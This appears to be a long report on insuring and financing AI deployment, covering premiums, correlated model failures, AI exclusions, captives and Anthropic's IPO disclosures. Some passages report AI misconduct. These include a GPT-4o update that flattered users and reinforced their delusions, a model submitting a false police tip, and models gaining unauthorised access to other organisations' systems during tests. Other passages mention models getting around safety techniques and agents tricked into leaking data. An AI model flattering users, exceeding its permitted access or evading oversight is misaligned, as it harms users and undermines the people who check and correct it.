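For Larkfield, severity is the $5,000 average cost of an error, probability is 1 in 10,000, and exposure is 1 million cases a year. Their product is the expected loss, $500,000. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design and safeguards, the sector, and accumulation, which is the risk of correlated losses. Suppose it sets the system factor at 0.9 because the safeguards are good, the sector factor at 1, and the accumulation factor at 1.2. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $600,000. A bank using the same agent would have a higher sector factor because its mistakes can bring regulatory action and market losses.

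Tests supply the probability and, together with past claims, help estimate severity. Trout and colleagues prefer to measure exposure by counting AI use directly rather than by the usual proxies, such as revenue or staff numbers. They note that a company's use tends to jump when it moves from a trial to full operation. If Larkfield ran 10,000 cases in a trial one year and 1 million the next, while its revenue barely changed, a premium based on revenue would miss a hundredfold increase in risk.

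Insurers have given large discounts for good safeguards before. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off for good security. Under their method, a deployer that halved its error rate could pay less at its next renewal, without waiting years for its claims record to improve.

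One weakness of the method is double counting. If the testers measured Larkfield's error rate with its safeguards switched on, the rate already reflects those safeguards, and a further discount for them in the system factor would reward Larkfield twice. The insurer would have to use that factor only for dangers the tests missed.

The accumulation factor is a bigger problem. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it is the greatest source of uncertainty and that traditional actuarial methods help least with it, and they do not explain how to calculate it. In the example of 1,000 customers, it would need to be about 5 for full cover and close to 1 for a policy that excluded the shared defect. Multiplying by the factor is also wrong, because if Larkfield halved its ordinary errors, the formula would reduce its accumulation charge too, even though the shared defect would be as likely and as costly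 as before. An insurer could fix this by adding a separate capital charge instead, based on how much it would owe if one model failed for everyone.

To estimate that sum, Trout and colleagues want specialist firms to model AI catastrophes in detail, as Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge have done for cyberattacks. Such a model describes an event, identifies which companies it would hit, and estimates the loss in a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 year. Jia and colleagues also favour simulation, and urge insurers to begin with scenarios and trial products instead of waiting for perfect data. Scenarios are more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its likelihood, because someone still has to supply a probability, such as 1%.

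Tests of the current version cannot supply it either. The method therefore works best for Larkfield's ordinary errors, where a better price is useful but not essential. The report's lead author, Cristian Trout, also works for AIUC, which would benefit if other insurers relied on such tests. Still, he and his colleagues openly acknowledge the gaps, and Jia and colleagues, who have no such product to sell, reach similar conclusions about the lack of data.

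### How many businesses share a point of failure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of business deployments. Trout and colleagues add that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud services on which AI agents run. Google appears in both groups, and a shop that buys its agent from a small software company may depend on Google without knowing it. These are broad market estimates, and Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents relies on the same developers, cloud services or tools.

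A single supplier can cause widespread damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that put US losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Early estimates put insured losses at $1.5 billion or less.

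CrowdStrike's bad update crashed fewer than 1% of Windows computers, but they included many that airlines, banks and hospitals could not do without. A supplier's market share can therefore be a poor guide to the damage it could cause. An AI developer could undo a bad update faster than CrowdStrike did, but it might take longer to notice the problem, because a model that leaks data or gives bad advice, unlike a crashed computer, may appear to work normally for weeks.

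AI has already produced smaller incidents of this kind. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew it about a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Researchers also found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that affected every agent built with it and could have exposed customer data. Trout and colleagues note that security researchers, not criminals, have discovered most of the known weaknesses.

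Some shared causes involve no technical fault. According to CSIS, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If a government restricts a model, businesses that rely on it may have to switch at short notice, which changes their risks. A court ruling that widened liability could raise the cost of claims for all deployers at once, whichever model they used. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

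### Could differences between customers limit the loss?

The calculation for 1,000 customers assumed that one defect would hit them all equally, but real customers use models from different developers, in different versions and with different safeguards. Trout and colleagues note that each developer maintains several families of models, which fail in different ways, and that most companies building applications keep a competing developer's model as a backup. Developers also fix flaws quickly and replace much of their technology every few months, so losses from a hidden defect have less time to build up than losses from asbestos did.

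The next table shows how much such differences could reduce the premium for full cover. In its second and third rows, the 1,000 customers are split equally among three developers, each with an independent 1% chance of a defect.

| Who the defect hits | Loss from defects in a 1-in-200 year | Premium per customer |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 customers together | $50 billion | About $5 million |
| All customers of one developer out of three | $16.7 billion | About $2.3 million |
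| Half the customers of one developer out of three, because safeguards protect the rest | $8.3 billion | About $1.4 million |
| Each customer separately | $950 million | About $1.04 million |

The reply is strong, because three developers and moderately varied safeguards would cut the premium by more than 70%. The remaining $1.4 million would still be 70% of what Larkfield pays for the model, but a business with a lot to lose might consider it.

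An insurer could count on more of this saving for some kinds of failure than for others. A backup helps when a model stops working, because the customer notices and switches, but it does not help with a data leak that no one has noticed. Fast repairs shorten each failure, but each new version can introduce another. Dividing customers among three developers helps only if the developers do not share the flaw. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that work on many developers' models, and instructions that spread from one agent to another. If the yearly chance of a flaw common to all three developers were even 0.6%, the 1-in-200-year loss would return to $50 billion, unless the customers' own safeguards prevented the loss.

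Agents can also fail by interacting with one another, as automated trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. Using different models might not prevent such a failure, because it could come from how the agents react to each other. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study this problem full-time.

No correlated AI failure has yet caused a catastrophic loss. This suggests that such disasters are not frequent, but it doesn't rule out rare ones. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, there would still be a 96% chance of getting through four years without one. An insurer would need about 300 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1%, and the AI models would have to stay the same throughout.

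Evidence about which customers depend on which suppliers would be quicker to collect. An insurer could ask each customer which model, version and cloud service its agent uses, which backup it keeps, and whether it has ever tried switching. With answers from all 1,000 customers, the insurer could work out the most it would owe if any one supplier failed, and offer lower prices to businesses that used less common models. Without them, it cannot tell which row of the table describes its customers, so the safe course is to assume the first row and cap what it will pay.

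## Buying insurance: what policies cover, exclude and cap

Larkfield, the invented furniture shop, may already have some insurance for its AI agent without asking for it. Most businesses hold several liability policies, and insurers wrote much of the wording before shops used AI models for customer service. If a policy covers an injury and does not mention AI, it can pay even when a chatbot caused the injury. This is called silent cover. Insurers never priced it, and many are now preparing to remove it.

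### Where an AI loss falls among ordinary policies

Each policy covers a particular kind of harm, usually regardless of the tool that caused it. The table gives typical US terms, though wording varies widely.

| Policy | What it normally pays for | An AI loss it might cover | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Physical injury, damaged property, libel and some advertising claims | A shopper breaks a hip after an agent misstates a bed's weight limit | Purely financial losses, lost data |
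| Professional liability | Clients' financial losses from mistakes in a service | An accountant's AI tool misreads a tax rule and the client overpays | Physical injury |
| Cyber | Costs and claims after a break-in or data leak | Strangers persuade an agent to reveal payment details | Wrong answers with no security failure |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims that a company's leaders misled or failed its investors | A company exaggerates what its AI can do and shareholders sue | Deliberate fraud |
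| Employment practices | Claims by staff and job applicants | Hiring software rejects older applicants | Claims by customers over their injuries |
| Crime | Stolen money | A deepfake of the finance director requests a transfer | Payments an employee was tricked into making, unless the policy adds them |

These policies would not pay for most of Larkfield's 100 bad cases a year. A refund the agent wrongly promised is a financial loss, which general liability does not cover, and few shops buy professional liability. Even a policy that covered the refund would probably have a deductible (the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays) above $5,000, the average cost of an error. Larkfield therefore needs insurance mainly for injuries and leaks.

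Some losses could fall under several policies. Leung and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes wrong because someone planted false information in a source it reads. This could count as a cyber intrusion or a technology error, so each insurer has a reason to say that the other should pay. The law firm Fenwick warns of "gap risk", in which insurers separately narrow their AI cover until no single policy gives comprehensive protection.

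The Geneva Association report by Jia and colleagues includes a table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, showing whether eight lines of corporate insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Of its 112 cells, CSIS counts 13 marked available, 9 limited and 90 excluded. That count overstates the gap, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. If each of the 14 risks had exactly one policy that fully covered it, 98 cells would still be marked excluded. Looking at individual risks is more useful. Injury, privacy breaches and discrimination in hiring all had cover available in at least one line, patent claims had it only under specialist policies, and some AI risks had none.

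### How insurers are removing silent cover

After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 led to claims under policies that weren't written with hacking in mind, Lloyd's of London told insurers in its market to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the same pattern unfolding faster with AI.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives summaries from Verisk, ISO's parent company:

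- CG 40 47 removes physical injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes physical injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to Lyons, the form broadly defines generative AI as a learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Larkfield's agent clearly meets this definition. Other systems are harder to classify. Lyons describes an AI camera on a production line that passes thousands of defective items before anyone notices. The exclusion might not apply because the camera sorts items and creates no content, although an insurer could argue that a "pass" result counts as a response.

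The words "arising out of" are also likely to cause disputes, because many US courts read them as requiring only a loose causal link. Suppose an AI tool wrote Larkfield's catalogue page for a bed, with the correct weight limit, and the bed collapsed because of a bad weld. The insurer would have a weak case for refusing to pay, but a stronger one if the page had also described the bed as suitable for two adults.

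W.R. Berkley, another US insurer, has proposed much broader wording. CSIS quotes a Berkley filing that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a human salesperson misstated the weight limit, but the injured shopper's lawyer blamed the chatbot. Larkfield might recover its costs under the ISO form by proving that no AI was involved. But it might lose its cover under wording like Berkley's simply because the lawyer had alleged that AI was used.

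Some insurers cover AI losses but cap them with a sub-limit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. If strangers got Larkfield's agent to leak payment details, the $50 million loss would consist of $40 million in shoppers' claims and repairs and $10 million in lost profit. A $10 million cyber policy would pay $10 million of that, or $1 million if it had a $1 million sub-limit for AI. In either case, Larkfield could truthfully tell its customers that it had $10 million of cyber insurance. Fenwick adds that insurers may also reduce cover by narrowing definitions in their basic forms, a change buyers are less likely to notice than a page headed "exclusion".

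When cover ends depends on the type of policy. General liability usually pays for injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues later. If Larkfield's insurer added an AI exclusion in January 2027, Larkfield would still be covered for an injury to a shopper in November 2026. Professional, cyber and directors' policies usually pay for claims made during the policy year, so a new exclusion can also remove cover for earlier mistakes that nobody has complained about yet.

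### Filing an exclusion and using it

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. CSIS also cites a report in The Information, a technology publication, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers by April.

Neither number shows how many businesses have lost cover. US insurers generally have to file new wording with state regulators before they put it in an ordinary policy, so an approved filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. The other insurers might add theirs to every policy they renew, or only when a customer's AI use worries them. The filings also leave out insurers in the "surplus lines" market for unusual risks, which can usually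 change their wording without a state's approval.

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them as of July 2026. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but said the extent would not be clear until renewals came in. But she thought insurers might hesitate because nearly every business now uses AI, which makes a policy that excludes it harder to sell. A competitor could also keep the cover and charge extra, she said.

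Lam argued that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who can't remove one risk may refuse the whole policy. The argument has some merit, since Larkfield would rather have fire and injury insurance that excludes AI than no insurance. But it would probably pay the same premium after the exclusion. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as finding that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", and an insurer that never charged for a risk has no obvious discount to give when it excludes that risk.

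Brokers, who earn money by finding cover for clients, are uneasy about the broadest AI exclusions. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

### Policies that name AI

A business that loses silent cover can buy affirmative cover, which explicitly covers AI losses. Some insurers both exclude AI losses and offer cover for them. Chubb, for example, has filed for exclusions and belongs to a Google Cloud insurance programme that added AI cover in 2025.

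Many of the new policies come from managing general agents, firms that design, price and sell insurance while other companies supply most or all of the money for claims. Leung and colleagues put Armilla, AIUC and Testudo in this group.

Munich Re's aiSure, the oldest of the main products, dates from 2018. A company that sells an AI system guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the system falls short. A seller might guarantee that its fraud detector will catch 95% of stolen cards, then see the rate fall to 90% as thieves change their habits. The guarantee covers results over many cases, so one disastrous error would not necessarily trigger a payout. The price rises with the volume of use, each guarantee has its own limit, and the seller has to report results regularly. CSIS notes that Munich Re itself evaluated one system it covers, an AI tool for screening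 mortgages.

Armilla's liability policy, launched in April 2025, covers errors by AI models and failures by AI agents. It is closer to what Larkfield needs, since a single wrong answer can lead to a claim. The insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital back the policy, and Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Armilla also sells a warranty that AI companies can offer to their own customers.

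AIUC advertises up to $50 million of cover for harm caused by AI agents, including false statements, leaked data and infringement of intellectual property. It ties the cover to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard. Insurers have a reason to audit carefully because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. That reason for trusting the audits is weaker for AIUC because it is a managing general agent and would not normally pay most of the claims itself. But such agents often receive a share of the profits and can lose their backers if claims are high, so AIUC may still have a financial reason to audit carefully.

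Testudo began selling AI liability cover to medium-sized businesses in January 2026, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's. Its public materials list fewer risks than AIUC's or Armilla's.

In June 2026, CFC, a specialist insurer based in London, added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing product lines. A customer with such a policy has less need to prove whether a loss was caused by an AI failure or a cyberattack. But AI losses presumably share the policy's limit with everything else it covers, so claims for ordinary cyberattacks could use up that limit in a bad year.

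A policy that names AI may still leave out the largest part of a loss. In December 2025 the cyber insurer Coalition announced cover for the costs of responding to deepfakes, such as investigation. Whether any stolen money is covered still depends on the wording of the victim's crime policy. In the Arup fraud, the stolen money was presumably a far larger loss than the response costs.

According to CSIS, these specialist products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. AIUC's maximum is as large as Larkfield's whole $50 million loss from a leak, but the leak comes from a defect in a shared model, and Leung and colleagues found that AIUC's public materials neither clearly cover nor exclude that kind of failure. Larkfield could therefore buy a policy written for AI and still be relying on silent cover for its worst loss. Several of the new products are also surplus lines policies,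 which state guarantee funds generally do not protect if the insurer fails.

### The market in 1,430 cells

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, as of May 2026, to see which threats were covered. The threats ranged from false statements to malicious add-ons for AI agents. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and trade press, with AI models helping to find sources and check consistency. The coders settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code where doubt remained.

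| Position | Cells | Share of the cells with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or too little evidence | 969 | |

Intellectual property claims and attempts to fool AI systems with altered input had the most affirmative cover, with nine products each, while false statements had eight. No product expressly covered "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of tools their company has not approved, and none covered the build-up of losses across many insurers' customers when one developer's model fails.

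These codes measure what insurers say in public. If a product page mentioned hallucinations, the coders counted them as covered without seeing the contract. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound, and they have no data on claims paid. They counted only three threats as excluded by the ISO forms, but say that a literal reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more. Both ways of counting could overstate how much insurers cover.

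The 52.7% also depends on which products were sampled. Fourteen of the 26 were affirmative AI products, so a large share of affirmative cells was likely. Each product counts equally, whether it has a few dozen customers or is a standard policy that millions of businesses hold. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of the economy's AI risk is insured.

A companion study by the same group matched the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's performance, which appeared in none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may prefer to cover what rarely happens, or a slow decline in accuracy may seldom make the news, whereas a $25 million theft does. The incident records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

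### One injury under three policies

Suppose the shopper whose bunk bed collapsed sues Larkfield over the agent's answer and wins $200,000, and Larkfield spends another $100,000 on lawyers. The three policies below are invented, but they use common kinds of terms.

| Policy | Insurer pays | Larkfield pays |
|---|---|---|
| General liability that does not mention AI, $10,000 deductible | $290,000 | $10,000 |
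| The same policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion | $0 | $300,000 |
| AI liability with a $5 million limit, $50,000 deductible | $250,000 | $50,000 |

Under the first policy, the insurer asks whether someone was physically injured during the policy year and whether Larkfield is legally liable. It does not need to know how the agent works. It appoints lawyers, pays the award and may learn only from the court papers that its customer uses AI.

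If the policy has the exclusion, the insurer reads in the shopper's complaint that the wrong answer came from a chatbot and declines the claim. Larkfield loses its legal defence as well as the $200,000. It could sue the insurer and argue that the injury arose out of the bed, or out of the shopper's failure to read the label, and that the chatbot was incidental. That argument might succeed in some states, but Larkfield would have to pay for a second lawsuit to make it.

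Under the AI policy, Larkfield reports the claim and hands over the conversation log. The insurer checks that the policy lists this agent, that Larkfield had kept the required safeguards on, and that a false statement caused the loss. It then pays everything above the deductible. If legal costs count towards the limit, as they often do, $4.75 million remains for the rest of the year. Larkfield should also have checked that the policy covers physical injury. Many policies for professional and technology errors exclude it because general liability insurance normally covers it. A business whose general liability policy excludes AI and whose AI policy excludes injury could pay two premiums and still bear the whole $300,000.

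If Larkfield held both the first and third policies, both might apply. The insurers could argue over which pays first, but Larkfield would be in a much better position.

### What the developers have bought

Developers face far larger claims than Larkfield does. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a copy of that report, all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's possible losses from lawsuits. The estimate is more than a year old, and OpenAI may have bought more cover since. Even $300 million would have paid for only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

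Accounts differ on who paid that $1.5 billion. CSIS says it comes from Anthropic's balance sheet, while Semafor, citing the Financial Times, says only that some of it does. As Sellers describes the October 2026 prospectus, insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, which fits Semafor's version better and suggests that insurers may have paid part of it. A substantial payment by insurers would show that a developer's older policies can cover claims over training data.

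Anthropic could afford the settlement, which equals about 0.6% of the $259 billion it has raised. Paying it did not prevent the company from going public. A developer with that much money can go without insurance for losses of this size. A much larger loss would be harder to absorb, because Anthropic has already promised computing suppliers more than it has raised.

Anthropic does not claim in its prospectus that insurance would fill that gap. It warns that a catastrophe could exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity, in a passage Nolan quotes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But it is consistent with what insurers' own advisers say. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said in 2025 that the industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

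The prospectus also discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, according to Sellers. This cover matters more once a company is public, because US law lets people who bought shares in the offering sue if the prospectus was materially misleading. Anthropic's offering raised about $92 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would leave those buyers with paper losses of around $9 billion. Few companies hold more than several hundred million dollars of directors' cover. Buyers would have to show that Anthropic had hidden or misstated something important, and the more than 90 pages of risk factors in the prospectus make that harder.

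AI claims against a company can also lead to claims against its directors. Abrams (2025), head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, considers whether Anthropic's copyright settlement points to this kind of liability. Shareholders might argue, for example, that the board should have asked where the company got the books it used. A directors' policy might then pay for the board's defence, but it would not normally reimburse the company for the copyright settlement itself.

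### Insuring yourself through a captive

When outside insurers offer too little coverage, a developer can set money aside for future claims or set up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' funds and setting up a captive, according to Asianet Newsable. CSIS reports that Anthropic has also explored a captive, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

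Suppose a developer puts $400 million into a captive, which sells it a policy with a $500 million limit and pays a reinsurer to cover the top $100 million. If a court orders the developer to pay $500 million, the captive pays $400 million and the reinsurer pays $100 million. Insurance has nominally paid the entire award, but the captive's $400 million was the developer's own money. The developer's premiums to the captive don't change this, because they only move money between two companies with the same owner.

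A captive still has some uses. Many reinsurers deal only with insurance companies, so a captive gives the developer access to them. It can also issue a policy for the developer to show customers whose contracts require one. Finally, regulators limit how freely the developer can withdraw money from it. Those limits could help people with claims against a developer that later goes bankrupt, since money in the developer's own savings account would be shared among all its creditors.

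But a captive with one owner does not spread losses across companies. An ordinary insurer can pay one customer's $500 million loss from the premiums of thousands of others, and a mutual insurer shared by several developers could do so on a smaller scale. A developer that wants its captive to offer $5 billion of cover instead of $500 million has to supply nearly all of the extra money itself or persuade reinsurers to provide it. Those reinsurers face the same lack of data and risk of simultaneous losses as the insurers that turned the developer down.

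## Raising money from shareholders who cannot inspect the product

When a developer insures itself through a captive, most of the money ultimately comes from its shareholders, who have been far more willing than insurers to back frontier AI. In late May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Less than six months later, it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

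### What Anthropic and OpenAI have raised

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The October prospectus, as reported in Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), shows that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Together, these equal 93% of all the money it had ever raised, but nearly half of the total raised had come in the May round, so the company had had little time to spend it.

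Profit has been less steady. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In an amended prospectus on 2 November, it reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of the year, partly because of the timing of payments.

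OpenAI has raised money despite large operating losses. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Investors valued it at $852 billion by June 2026, when it filed confidentially to go public, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI wanted a valuation of up to $1 trillion and might list as early as September. OpenAI apparently has not yet priced the offering.

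Anthropic priced its offering on 18 November at $83 a share. The expected range had been $70 to $78, and the company had increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The banks running the sale also had an option to buy extra shares, which presumably explains why the final total was about $92 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon.

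The leading developers, then, have not found equity hard to raise. These figures are weaker evidence about smaller developers, which don't have comparable sales. They also don't prove that even Anthropic has raised enough, because its commitments to buy or lease computing had reached about $895 billion by November.

### Why shareholders accept a risk that insurers refuse

Suppose an insurer sells a developer $300 million of cover for a $15 million premium, and an investor buys $300 million of the developer's shares. There is a 10% chance that a disaster within the year will use up the whole policy and make the shares worthless. Otherwise there are no claims and the shares rise by 30%.

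The insurer collects $15 million and pays out an average of $30 million, so it expects to lose $15 million. The investor has a 90% chance of gaining $90 million and a 10% chance of losing $300 million, for an average gain of $51 million. Both have $300 million at stake in the same disaster, but only the investor shares in the developer's success. The insurer would need a premium above $30 million to expect a profit.

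A 30% gain is modest by recent standards. An investor in Anthropic's May round had a paper gain of roughly 45% when the company priced its public offering in November, after adjusting for the new money the offering brought in.

Shareholders also cannot lose more than their stake, so if a court awarded victims more than the developer could pay, the shareholders would not owe the rest. Most large shareholders diversify. A pension fund with 2% of its money in Anthropic would lose that 2% if the company collapsed, and could make it up in an ordinary year on its other investments.

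Diversification protects a fund less when an event that hurts one of its holdings also hurts the others. Many funds that own Anthropic also own Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all hold Anthropic shares and earn revenue that depends on demand for AI. A scandal confined to one developer might send its customers to a competitor that the fund also owns. But a disaster that led governments to restrict every frontier model would hurt all of these holdings, and investors who took that possibility seriously would demand a higher return from each.

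### What a small chance of catastrophe does to a share price

A common way to value a company with steady growth is to divide next year's cash flow by the gap between the return investors require and the rate of growth:

> Value = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return − growth)

With a required return of 10% and growth of 6%, the gap is 4%, and the company is worth 25 times next year's cash flow.

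Now suppose that each year there is also a 1% chance that the company loses everything. Cash flow still grows by 6% if the company survives, but average growth across all cases falls to about 4.9% (1.06 × 0.99 ≈ 1.049). The gap between the discount rate and average growth widens to 5.1%, so the company is worth about 20 times next year's cash flow.

| Yearly chance of total loss | Value, in years of next year's cash flow | Share of value lost |
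|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | None |
| 0.1% | About 24 | 3% |
| 0.5% | About 22 | 12% |
| 1% | About 20 | 21% |
| 2% | About 16 | 35% |

If Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation already allowed for a 1% yearly chance of ruin, eliminating that chance would add about $400 billion. Shareholders therefore have a strong reason to want a safe developer, even if they care only about the share price.

But faster growth can offset the risk of ruin. A company that grows by 7% a year with a 1% yearly chance of ruin is worth 24.6 times next year's cash flow, almost as much as one that grows by 6% with no such risk. If releasing models faster and testing them less added one percentage point to growth and one to the yearly chance of disaster, shareholders would be nearly indifferent. The disaster would also harm other people, whose losses the formula counts only if they can collect from the company.

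The table is only a rough guide to Anthropic. At 20 times cash flow, a value of $1.5 trillion would require $75 billion of cash next year, but operations brought in less than $4 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors are mostly paying for profits many years away, which a repeated yearly risk reduces more than near-term profits. A 1% yearly chance of ruin lowers expected cash flow by 1% one year from now and by 18% in 20 years. But the danger may be concentrated in the next decade, while developers learn to control their models. A 1% yearly chance that lasted only ten years would reduce the value of the shares by at most about 10%.

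### What investors cannot see

To use this formula, an investor needs the yearly chance of ruin, and the developer holds most of the evidence about it. Outsiders cannot try a model that the developer has not released, and they may never see the test results it used to decide whether to release one. They learn about incidents mainly when the developer discloses them or someone else notices. Police officials in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Investors cannot count similar incidents that never reached the police or the press.

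Before a private funding round, large investors carry out due diligence by reading contracts, questioning managers, calling customers and checking the accounts. This can show whether customers are paying and how quickly they could leave. It is much less useful for judging the model, because a fund with a few weeks and no AI researchers is unlikely to find a danger that the developer's own tests have missed.

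Investors can limit their losses by funding a company in stages. Suppose a fund intends to invest $10 billion and thinks there is a 50% chance that the next model will disappoint. If it invests $2 billion now and holds the rest until after the release, it has $2 billion at risk when the model comes out instead of $10 billion, but the remaining shares will cost more if the model succeeds. Investors also learn more about sales than about safety from a release, since a model with a dangerous flaw may sell well for a year before anyone finds the flaw.

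Convertible notes give investors some of a lender's protection and a share of any gains, and the investor and the company don't have to agree on what the company is worth today. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion, and the loan can convert into shares at the next funding round's price or at a price based on a company value of $100 billion, whichever is lower. If the next round values the company at $300 billion, the investor receives shares worth about $3 billion. If the company fails first, the investor is a creditor and gets paid before the shareholders, although there may be little left.

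Google and Amazon have financed Anthropic through agreements to buy its notes. As its cloud suppliers, they can see changes in demand before other investors can. But their support is an imperfect signal to those investors, because a cloud company may earn enough from Anthropic's computing bills to justify an investment that would be a poor one for a pension fund.

Large investors in an ordinary start-up often get board seats, which let them ask directly about tests and incidents. Anthropic's shareholders have little such power. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single share, and the company's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. The directors must also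 balance shareholders' profits against the long-term benefit of humanity. Shareholders who think Anthropic is taking too many risks, or too few, can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

Before the prospectus came out, outsiders didn't know how this control would work. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 in a June note, but said the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the company disclosed who would control it. This was the widest range on PitchBook's scorecard.

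Securities disclosure is the only one of these remedies available to every investor. It matters most to small investors, who could not interview managers or negotiate a convertible note and so depend on the prospectus and on their right to sue if it misleads them. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in the offering for these investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Neither protection replaces an inspection of the product, and the cover of the prospectus carries the required notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

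### What 69,800 words of risk factors tell investors

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when they filed to go public (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Most of the risk factors concern familiar topics such as competition, customers and regulation, but some describe how the company's models behave. The table lists several of these disclosures, along with what an investor would need to know to estimate the cost of each risk.

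| What Anthropic discloses | What an investor would still need to know |
|---|---|
| Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests | How many tests it ran, and whether its fixes worked |
| Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research | How much of that work a person checks |
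| Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline | How accurate its measurements are now |
| People have circumvented its safeguards against misuse and may do so again | How often, and how much harm followed |
| It may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" | What precautions that will trigger, and what they will cost |

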